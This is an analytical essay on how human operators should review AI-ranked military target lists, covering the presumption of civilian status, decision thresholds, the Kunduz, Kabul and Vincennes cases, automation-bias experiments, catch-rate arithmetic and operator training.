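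The new starting point leaves commanders a good deal of freedom. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that the Manual sets no fixed standard of proof. Commanders who act in good faith and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt", though not on speculation. What counts as reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. When it announced the update, the Department of Defense also stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

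Nasu and Watts think the 2023 revision of the DOD Manual goes further than the treaty, because American troops must presume civilian status even when nothing has raised a doubt. They also think it is unsettled whether customary law includes this presumption. A former military legal adviser raises a more practical objection in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*. Targeting almost always involves some doubt, and a lawyer who tells a commander to presume civilian status should be able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption, but the Manual gives no figure.

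This complaint is fair, but the presumption still determines who has to give reasons. It requires whoever wants the strike to explain why the evidence is good enough, whereas without it an operator who rejects a proposal may have to explain what is wrong with the software's evidence. When a list contains hundreds of proposals and an operator has two minutes for each, many cases will end without anyone having shown whether the evidence is good enough, and the presumption then determines the outcome.

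The revision was part of a wider American effort to reduce civilian harm, and that effort has since shrunk. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian-protection centre cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant. An operator with doubts may therefore have fewer specialists to ask.

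### Five things an operator can do

An operator in doubt can hold or suspend a strike as well as approve or cancel it. The table is a working guide based on the duties described above, and local rules of engagement may be stricter.

| Choice | Signs that call for it | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The site is on the no-strike list; the image doesn't match the label; the only evidence is a sign that many civilians share | Record the reason, so that the next shift sees it if the proposal returns |
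| Ask for more information | An innocent explanation fits the evidence, and somebody could test it | Put a specific question to a specific source |
| Refer upward | The rules reserve the decision; reliable sources contradict each other; the expected harm exceeds the approval limit | Send the doubt along with the score |
| Wait | Civilians are present but will probably leave; the images are old and new ones are coming | Set a time to look again, and repeat the checks then |
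| Stop a strike under way | Civilians appear; the coordinates and the description lead to different places; the crew has lost the target and found something similar | Say "stop" first and explain afterwards |

Operators can easily confuse waiting with seeking more information. An operator who waits without a specific question will have the same evidence an hour later, and probably more people impatient for an answer. Operators may also refer a proposal upward when they should have rejected it themselves. If a target is labelled "rocket launcher" but the image shows a water tanker, the operator should reject the proposal, because there is nothing for a general to decide.

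Most of these choices disappear once someone has fired. Sassòli and Quintin cite a flight time of about 100 minutes for some Tomahawk cruise missiles, and note that the duty to cancel then depends on whether the missile's design allows people to abort or divert it. A bomb that falls for a few seconds leaves no time to do either. When planners choose a weapon in phase 3, they therefore also decide whether anyone can respond if a bus stops beside the warehouse. A gunship or artillery battery that fires many rounds can stop between them if somebody alerts the crew.

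Having a person in the process doesn't guarantee that they can stop a strike. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a guard whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. The guard checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing, so the error harms nobody. They add that people may lack the understanding, the time or the state of mind to intervene like this. The guard had a clear picture and no deadline, but many operators lack one or both.

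### A rule for approving, and what it leaves out

Decision theory has a rule for deciding whether to approve a strike. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, G the gain from a right strike and L the loss from a wrong one. Approval gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its average value is pG − (1 − p)L. Rejection is worth zero, so approval is better only if p is greater than L/(L + G). If L is 19 times G, p must exceed 19/20, or 95%.

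The rule doesn't account for the option of waiting. If the loss from a mistaken strike (L) is 19, the gain from hitting a real target (G) is 1, and the probability that the target is real (p) is 97%, approving now is worth 0.97 − 0.57, or 0.40. If a drone could settle the question in ten minutes, with a 20% chance that a real target gets away in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.97 × 0.8, or about 0.78. Striking at once is then better only if p exceeds L/(L + 0.2G), which is about 99%. The G in the rule should therefore include only what the army would lose by holding back, which may be close to nothing for a building that will still be there tomorrow.

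The law requires more than this rule, even when the rule includes the option to wait. The duty to make feasible checks applies however high p is. The rule also lets a target's value make up for weak identification, as did the formula that put a doubtful command post at the top of a list. If G equals L, a probability just over one half is enough, and a larger G lowers the threshold further. The American and Norwegian manuals come close to this when they count military advantage, or the need to attack, among the factors for judging doubt. But neither sets a rate at which advantage can replace evidence, and both still require the commander to judge whether the person or object is a lawful target.

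L covers only the harm from striking the wrong target. A strike on the right target may also kill people nearby, but that harm falls under a separate legal test, proportionality. Sari notes that this test has to come after verification, because it applies only to attacks on military objectives. If L included both kinds of harm, a low expected toll among people nearby could offset a weak identification.

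Wood and Rebera object to formulas more generally. They argue that practical judgement cannot be written down as rules, and that a system may correctly identify enemy fighters while missing reasons not to attack them. A commander is free to act on such reasons because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but rarely requires them. A formula can still reveal inconsistency. For example, an officer who claims that a wrong strike is 19 times worse than a missed one but approves strikes at 80% is being inconsistent, because that ratio implies a threshold of 95%.

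The system's score can't be used directly as p. It may be poorly calibrated, as discussed earlier, and it usually covers only part of what must be true when the weapon lands, while p has to cover all of it. In the contested press reports about Lavender that Wolf uses as an illustration, a second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when a target reached home. An error in that alert would not show in the person's rating. Say there is a 95% chance that a man is a fighter, a 90% chance that the person in the house is that man, and a 97% chance that he hasn't surrendered or been wounded out of the fight. Multiplying these gives about 83%, well below the 95% score on the screen.

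### Kunduz, Kabul and the *Vincennes*

None of the following attacks is known to have begun with an AI-ranked list. They matter here because official investigators reconstructed in detail what the people involved could have noticed.

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. By the organisation's count, 42 people died. A US Central Command investigation released in April 2016 found that the crew had taken off early to support troops, without the no-strike list loaded. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service building that the Taliban had taken. After an apparent missile threat, the aircraft moved further away, and from there the coordinates led its sensors to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the spoken description and chose the hospital. When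 the aircraft came closer, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

The clearest sign to stop was that two ways of finding the target gave different answers. Headquarters had another chance to stop the attack about a minute before it began, when the crew sent the coordinates of the building it was going to hit. The hospital's coordinates were on headquarters' no-strike list, and a program could have compared the two sets instantly, but nobody made the connection.

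Twelve minutes into the attack, Médecins Sans Frontières telephoned the Americans. The headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the firing had ended. On the narrow reading of "apparent", the crew may never have had a duty to cancel, and its main failure was in verifying the target. But the phone call gave the headquarters direct notice that American forces were attacking a hospital.

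An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the Americans had intelligence that another attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours before striking it. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he loaded held water.

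Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported in November 2021 that confirmation bias and poor communication had contributed to the mistake. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child about two minutes before launch, although he said viewers would have had to be looking for a child to notice. He recommended, among other things, giving someone in the strike team the job of challenging the prevailing view.

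Nearly all of the eight hours of video was more of the same kind of evidence, so it verified less than its length suggests. The watchers saw each stop and each container as fitting their theory because they already believed it. Asking someone outside the team about the aid organisation's office, where the car stopped, might have been more useful than another hour of watching. The child's presence called for an immediate halt instead, which depended on someone watching the courtyard rather than the car.

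The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found from the recorded data that Aegis had worked properly. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One of them also associated it with a military signal, probably because his equipment was still picking up another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had left.

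Captain Will Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he decided to fire on the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that it might be a threat. Fogarty thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might explain the false reports. The display made the error easier to make because operators had to compare successive altitude figures to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Someone could have corrected the captain's understanding by reading out two of those figures, ten seconds apart.

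The crew of the *Vincennes* made a mistake even though the ship's software was right, so a general instruction to distrust the software would not have helped. At Kunduz, too, the coordinates were eventually right. The cases are also a reason not to rely too heavily on the trained intuition that Wood and Rebera value, since experienced people in all three had a strong sense of what they were seeing. A sensible compromise is to let operators stop a strike when they feel uneasy, but not let them override a warning sign because they feel confident.

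### What holding back costs

Captain Will Rogers, whose ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired at the aircraft. An officer who remembers only one of these cases will either hold fire too long or shoot too soon.

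Critics of the 2023 American revision, which adopted a presumption of civilian status, think it is dangerous to make hesitation part of doctrine. The old Manual warned that such a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians, which would put more civilians at risk. Nasu and Watts ask whether the Pentagon tested the new rule in realistic training before adopting it. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, argues that the rule could endanger both groups. Fighters already had an incentive to hide among civilians before 2023, because any rule that requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians protects a fighter who looks like a civilian. None of these critics shows that the presumption has made troops slower or civilians less safe.

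The harm done by holding a strike depends mostly on whether the target can still be attacked later. Suppose that of 100 doubtful cases, 90 are real targets and ten are civilian, and that a wrong strike is five times as bad as a right one is good. Striking all 100 gains 90 and loses 50, so rejecting every case would give up a net benefit of 40. If staff instead hold all 100 until they find out which ten are civilian, and lose a fifth of the real targets in the meantime, they gain 72 and avoid the loss of 50. Most AI-ranked lists consist of buildings, vehicles and people that analysts have followed for days, so a short hold will often do little harm. It can do much more when the target is a rocket launcher that is about to fire.

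The objection is strongest in the case of the Kabul strike. If another bomb at the airport would have killed about 180 people, and a mistaken strike would kill ten, the rule would allow a strike once the chance of a bomb exceeded 10/190, or about 5%. It would therefore approve an attack on a car with a 6% chance of carrying a bomb. Out of 100 such cars, 94 would carry no bomb, and striking them all would kill 940 people in those cases to save 1,080. The law forbids this even though it would save more people than it killed, and defenders of the presumption should admit that following it can lead to more deaths.

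But the calculation assumes that holding fire means letting the car through. If guards could stop nine bombers in ten before they reached the crowd, striking a car that carried a bomb would save only 18 lives on average, and the threshold would rise to 10/28, or about 36%. Even then, the rule would allow strikes on some cars that probably carried no bomb.

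## How often operators catch a wrong recommendation

The duty to hold or cancel a strike protects civilians only if someone notices that a proposed target is wrong. The catch rate is the share of false positives that an operator rejects. If a program wrongly proposes ten bakeries as arms stores and the operator rejects seven, the catch rate is 70%.

Two opposite tendencies can distort an operator's decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads operators to catch fewer wrong recommendations. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right, which causes an army to miss real targets.

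Automation bias can produce errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a bakery that the system labelled an arms store. It can also produce errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, such as overlooking a clinic that it didn't flag. The experiments most similar to targeting measured only errors of commission.

### West Point cadets and ten aircraft

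The most direct evidence on military personnel comes from an online experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in May 2025, offering a tiny course bonus, and 44.6% finished. The public group came from a 2022 survey in nine countries. The researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university, to make the two groups similar in age and education.

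Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They compared the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail with a guide. Five practice rounds had no time limit, and participants learned after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and features partly or completely hidden.

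After most answers, participants received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers then reminded participants of their first answer and let them change it. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

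To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%. Members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%.

### Why 3.9% and 8.3% describe the same cadets

The 516 rounds include many in which the AI's advice was correct, so a rate based on all of them understates how often people follow wrong advice when they get it. About half the advice was wrong, so the rate among wrong-advice rounds is roughly twice as high. Kahn and colleagues estimated it from 870 such rounds across both groups, adjusting for attitudes to AI, background in AI, practice scores, age and sex. They found a rate of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

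Even so, cadets caught fewer than 91.7% of the mistakes, because the 8.3% rate leaves out those who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI confirmed it. They kept their answer, so they don't count as having followed the advice.

Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The table assumes that first answers in the easier test rounds were as accurate as those in practice.

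| Out of 100 rounds with wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already wrong, and the AI agreed with it | 23 | 48 |
| First answer right, then changed to match the AI | 8 | 18 |
| First answer right and kept | 69 | 34 |

On this estimate, the catch rate was about 69% for cadets and 34% for the public. The cadets' true figure may be somewhat lower, since the test rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds didn't. Most of the mistakes got through because the participant couldn't identify the aircraft in the first place, and so couldn't have corrected the bad advice even if they had resisted it.

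### Did almost half reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the counted rounds, and members of the public did so in 45.1%. The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does little against algorithm aversion.

These two percentages probably greatly overstate the aversion. Only about half of the 516 cadet rounds contained correct advice, so 229 rejections of it would be nearly nine in ten. That is hard to believe, because the cadets were mostly right to begin with and good advice would usually have agreed with them.

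The likely cause is that participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer. Under that definition, a cadet who answered "enemy", was correctly advised "enemy" by the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues say the counted rounds were those in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would exclude such cases. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of those rounds, make about 519 rounds with advice. The count of 516 therefore appears to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

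Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. They also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, but Fogarty's findings fit a misreading of the display at least as well, and misreading needs a different remedy from distrust.

### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helped, but say they can't prove it. Cadets scored 0.41 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, against 0.25 for the public, and 59% of them were studying science or engineering, against 36% of the public. They were also more sceptical. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about seven percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by about 27 points. Yet cadets were more excited about AI than the public and saw more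 benefits in it, so their scepticism wasn't simply dislike of AI.

The gap remains after adjusting for measured differences in background, attitudes and skill, but the adjustment can't account for everything else that separates the groups. All the cadets were at one American academy, while the public lived in nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. This is true of the first answer, but people's willingness to believe an AI adviser could easily have changed in those three years.

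Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. In the experiment, however, "extensively tested" advice was wrong as often as any other, so cadets who relied on the description gained nothing. Outside the experiment, relying on such descriptions makes sense as long as they are true, but an operator who has only the supplier's word for that is in much the same position as the cadets.

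### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The main analysis counts every change, including those that corrected a mistake, so it measures how much the advice influenced participants rather than how often they were wrong.

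People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding of a subject. The pattern is plausible, but few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly. The researchers also couldn't assign anyone a background in AI, so people with more of it may have differed in other ways.

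Knowledge of AI seems to have improved both the number and the quality of the changes people made. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes prompted by AI advice were corrections for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with extensive background.

Skill at the task made participants somewhat less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. When the advice came from a supposedly well-tested human analyst, participants changed about 24% of their answers regardless of practice score. Safeguards may therefore need to cover advice from confident colleagues as much as advice from AI.

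### A robot that advised at random

People deferred to the AI far more often in experiments that asked them whether to kill. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

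In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

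The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. It didn't analyse the pictures, and its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and online participants in 67.3%. They went against their first judgement on whether to fire in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases, respectively.

Students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time. For online participants, the figures were 65.0% and 41.3%. Online accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing because the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct answer. A student who always switched to the robot's answer would have been right in only about 28% of the trials where the robot disagreed. The robot disagreed in half the trials, and participants almost always kept their answer in the other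 half, so accuracy over a whole session fell by about nine percentage points for students and 12 for online participants.

Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random and gave them no information.

These reversal rates are far above those in the aircraft experiment, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed. The difference is still large when the aircraft experiment is limited to rounds in which a wrong AI contradicted a right answer. Using the rough estimate in the table, cadets gave way in about 11% of those rounds (8 of 77) and the public in about 35% (18 of 52).

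The robot's presentation explains little of this deference. Students reacted to a life-sized robot in the room much as they did to a projection on a wall. Online, participants deferred to the machine in 65.1% of disagreements when its verdict appeared in a plain text box, and in 67.9% when an animated humanoid delivered it.

The lack of anything to check the advice against probably explains more. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the advice with visible features. In the drone task, the symbol had vanished, so they could compare the advice only with a faint memory. Average confidence in the first answer was about 55 out of 100. It was about 66 among those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed, and about 49 among those who changed it.

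When two sources disagree about a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to follow the more accurate one. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so changing their answer to match the robot's was consistent with what they believed. But they had no grounds for that belief, because nobody had told them how often the robot was right. In the laboratory, the one practice trial may have misled participants, because the researchers had programmed the robot to agree with them. An operator who doesn't know a system's error rate also has to guess whether the system is more accurate than they are.

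Participants who first judged people to be civilians were less willing to reverse that judgment than those who first judged them to be enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold back. But these participants had decided for themselves that the people were civilians, while an operator who opens a list of proposed targets sees people already labeled as enemies.

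Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't resemble real military procedure and wasn't especially stressful. They recommend repeating it with soldiers and police. Their results show how readily people accept advice they can't check, but the 58% and 67% figures are not estimates of a targeting cell's error rate.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Other recent military research deals with attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, the kind senior leaders make about a whole war. The survey took place in October 2023 among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, according to the conference abstract *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025). It was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of an imaginary system and compare people's reactions to measure how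 much each feature matters.

In *Trust but verify* (2024), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Lushenko writes that service members' trust in a machine depends on its technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Overall, the officers surveyed questioned the merits of working with such machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. They had far more experience than cadets, but the conjoint survey gave them no wrong recommendations to catch. An officer who expresses doubts about AI in a questionnaire can still approve its recommendations at the end of a long shift.

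*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared a robot with a human adviser in military decisions that raised ethical problems. Participants often doubted the robot's right to advise them, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

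People can't always tell what has influenced them, so their written explanations are weak evidence that advice had no effect. Operators may also be more willing to let a computer settle a factual question, such as whether a shape is a lorry, than a moral one, such as whether an attack is right. If so, they may be least careful in checking the factual labels on which the rest of the decision depends.

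### The Air Force trials measured planning

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which brought serving personnel and software companies together in Las Vegas. The host squadron's commander, quoted by the Department of Defense, compared the conditions to real battle management. In the second trial, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*.

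The third trial, in September, tested software that drew up courses of action, or plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. The U.S. Air Force reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems produced these plans in under a minute and that 97% of the plans from the best systems were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

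The comparison is between the best software and typical human performance, but the gap is so wide that this choice probably doesn't explain all of it. The results are of little use for judging human review, because a plan can be viable and tactically valid but aimed at the wrong building. Neither the speed nor the 97% figure measures how often a person spotted a bad plan.

Software that generates more options can also produce more unsound ones, even when each option is less likely to be unsound. If the figures from the two trials applied to the same system, the software would produce 300 options for every ten from people. About five of the people's options would be unsound, compared with nine of the software's. Those nine would be a much smaller share of the list and probably harder to spot.

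### From an experiment to a target list

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, so they already had a view to defend. Kahn and colleagues also reminded participants of their first answer. An operator with a ranked list reads "probable arms store" before looking at a single image, and may never form an independent view. Operators could well catch fewer wrong recommendations as a result, though these experiments didn't compare answering first with seeing the advice first.

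Other differences could raise operators' catch rate. A cadet had a few seconds, one picture and nobody to ask, while an operator may be able to send a drone, call an aid organisation or consult a colleague. But the operator's question is usually harder, because a cadet could identify an aircraft from the shape of its wing, while an operator can't tell what is in a warehouse from a photograph of its roof.

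Kahn and colleagues suggest testing sergeants and mid-career officers, whose experience might make them more or less prone to automation bias than cadets. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the results come from one group of student volunteers, so they are weak evidence of how a targeting staff would perform in a war.

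### What the catch rate does to 139 proposals

The list from the earlier example contained 139 proposals, 90 military and 49 civilian. Suppose operators wrongly reject 10% of the military targets and approve the other 81. If they catch 80% of the civilian objects, they also approve the remaining ten or so, which makes about 10 of 91 approvals wrong. If they catch only 40%, about 29 of 110 approvals are wrong.

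The next table adds two more kinds of operator. One is suspicious of the software and rejects 40% of real targets. The other rejects one proposal in ten without looking at it.

| Operator | Military objects approved | Civilian objects approved | Civilian share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly rejects 10% | 81 | 10 | 11% |
| Catches 40%, wrongly rejects 10% | 81 | 29 | 27% |
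| Catches 80%, wrongly rejects 40% | 54 | 10 | 15% |
| Rejects 10% of everything at random | 81 | 44 | 35% |

The suspicious operator approves no fewer civilian objects than the first operator and rejects 27 more real targets. Rejecting more proposals protects civilians only if the extra rejections include civilian objects. The random operator leaves the list's error rate unchanged at 35%, though the record of rejections might look like diligence.

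The number of rejections sets an upper limit on the catch rate. An operator who rejects 14 of the 139 proposals can't have caught more than 14 of the 49 civilian objects, or 29%, even if every rejection was correct. An army that knows roughly how many proposals are wrong can tell when its operators are rejecting too few, without investigating individual cases.

If operators caught 69% of wrong recommendations, the experimental estimate for cadets, they would approve about 15 civilian objects, or 16% of all approvals. If they caught 34%, the estimate for the public, they would approve about 32, or 29%. These figures give a sense of scale but are not forecasts, because identifying aircraft and judging warehouses are very different tasks.

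### Two minutes or 20

If a 20-minute review of each proposal caught 80% of the civilian objects and a two-minute review caught 40%, the longer review would catch about 20 more civilian objects. It would take one operator more than 46 hours instead of under five, or roughly two extra hours for each additional object caught. These catch rates are assumed for the arithmetic, and no experiment described here measured how they vary with review time.

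Whether operators can spend 20 minutes on each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the time available. Ten operators could finish the 20-minute reviews in under five hours, as quickly as one person could finish the shorter ones. A commander who says there was no time for the longer reviews may mean that there were too few reviewers.

If the staff can't grow, carefully checking some proposals protects civilians only if the unchecked ones can't proceed. With ten hours of operator time, a 20-minute review covers 30 proposals. If those are a typical sample, operators approve about 20, of which two are civilian. If the other 109 wait, the army has far fewer targets and makes far fewer mistakes. If they go forward unchecked, they include about 38 more civilian objects, and the total of 40 is worse than the 29 from reviewing everything for two minutes.

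A fictional scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, has an even shorter deadline. A commander has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended with a score of 0.94, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. The scenario concerns a single urgent target rather than a long list. Its author wrote it to prepare officers for something they might face.

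### What the experiments show about time

The nearest evidence on time pressure comes from the aircraft task. In Horowitz and Kahn's analysis, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 after human advice. These rounds had a limit of seven seconds instead of ten, had completely hidden features, and always came last. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the shorter limit, the hidden features, or tiredness or practice.

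More changes don't necessarily mean more errors, because half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn didn't set out to test whether time limits increase automation bias, because they consider this well established by earlier research. That research was mostly about other work, such as aviation and medicine.

The drone experiments show that time alone isn't enough for people to catch a wrong recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues let participants deliberate for as long as they liked, but in most disagreements the participants still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. They had no further evidence to examine, so they could only use extra time to doubt their memory.

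The same limit applies to an operator who checks a proposal by looking again at the software's own images. In the earlier example of ten wrongly flagged warehouses, the operator could spot only three of the mistakes from the images, because the lorries at the other seven were real. The operator can therefore catch at most 30% of the mistakes this way, however long the review lasts. A longer review helps if the operator uses the time to get new information, for example by finding a daytime photograph or calling someone who knows the street. The 80% catch rate assumed for a 20-minute review depends on such information being available.

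Wood and Rebera argue that human judgement is a finite resource that an army can use up. They did not measure this, but their argument suggests that an operator might catch fewer errors in the 46th hour on the list than in the first. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 60% for the second half of the list, operators would miss about 15 civilian objects instead of ten.

More accurate software could also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 50 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

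A more accurate list still helps even if operators become less alert. At the stricter threshold, the program proposed 60 military objects and about five civilian ones. If operators relaxed and their catch rate halved to 40%, about three of their 57 approvals would be wrong, compared with ten of 91 for alert operators using the longer list.

The danger is greater when the list gets worse and operators keep checking it the same way. Suppose the same relaxed operators use the same program in the district where it proposes 18 military objects and about 50 civilian ones. If they catch 40% of the wrong recommendations, they would approve about 16 military objects and 30 civilian ones, so almost two in three approvals would be wrong.

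## Training operators and auditing their decisions

In the last example, the screens looked the same in the new district as before, so the relaxed operators had no reason to check harder unless someone had taught them that the share of wrong proposals varies from place to place. Training can teach them this in advance, and an audit can show whether they act on it.

### What an operator needs to know

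Assaad and Dorsey want armed forces to train operators in the technical use of a system and in their legal accountability for using it. Operators who review proposals also need to know what data the system lacks and that they may refuse a proposal.

Operators should know roughly how many of the system's proposals in 100 are wrong for the type of object and area they are working on, and what the usual mistakes look like. A general warning that the system can be wrong does little. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, the robot gave participants this warning, and they still deferred to it in most disagreements. Operators would probably learn more from going through 50 past mistakes with the images and the correct answers.

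Operators should also be able to list the sources the system doesn't use. For example, an operator who knows that the system has no access to aid agencies' delivery schedules has a reason to ask about them when a van keeps driving to a wood at night.

Operators need to know enough law to state what fact would make a target lawful, and to notice when the evidence identifies the building but doesn't show that it is a lawful target. They also need to know when they must stop a strike and whom to call.

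Finally, operators need the authority to refuse, preferably in writing. An article on The Cove ends by reminding Australian soldiers that they can say no, but soldiers will find that hard to believe if their headquarters counts approvals. Tollast and colleagues cite British planning slides that express a goal as a number of targets in a given time. An operator measured against such a goal soon learns that refusals count against them. Exercises could include cases in which refusal is the right answer and an instructor plays an impatient commander.

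### What armed forces teach

According to Kahn and colleagues, West Point introduces cadets in every major to working with AI, and made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–2025 academic year. Their experiment couldn't establish whether this teaching improved the cadets' results.

Other American training came out of a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, described several courses in its May 2026 evaluation of the plan. Joint Special Operations Command wrote training on cognitive bias and added it to mission rehearsals and deployment preparation. The Army reopened a school for red teams, groups that independently challenge a plan, and ran the first course from late August to early October 2023. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence began teaching a foundations course, which 212 people completed before the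 Pentagon cut the centre's staff, according to The Intercept (2026). The Joint Staff also revised its targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60, in September 2024 to include lessons on civilian harm.

The Inspector General concluded that the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, still needed standard training on cognitive bias and common standards for positive identification. Most had not carried out strikes recently and had to write much of their own training. The Joint Staff replied that it already shares such material, but the Inspector General judged that this didn't address the recommendation. The Inspector General evaluated whether the department had carried out its plan, not whether people who took the courses made fewer mistakes.

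Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles, but according to an article in The Cove, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard a commander must meet when software has recommended the target. The article proposes teaching the subject to new officers and at staff college.

In Britain, Tollast and colleagues found that people who work in targeting often disagree about how their jobs will change under the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons. One of the defence ministry's principles for targeting is "automation by default, human by exception". Instructors can hardly train people to handle the exceptions until the ministry has decided which cases need a person.

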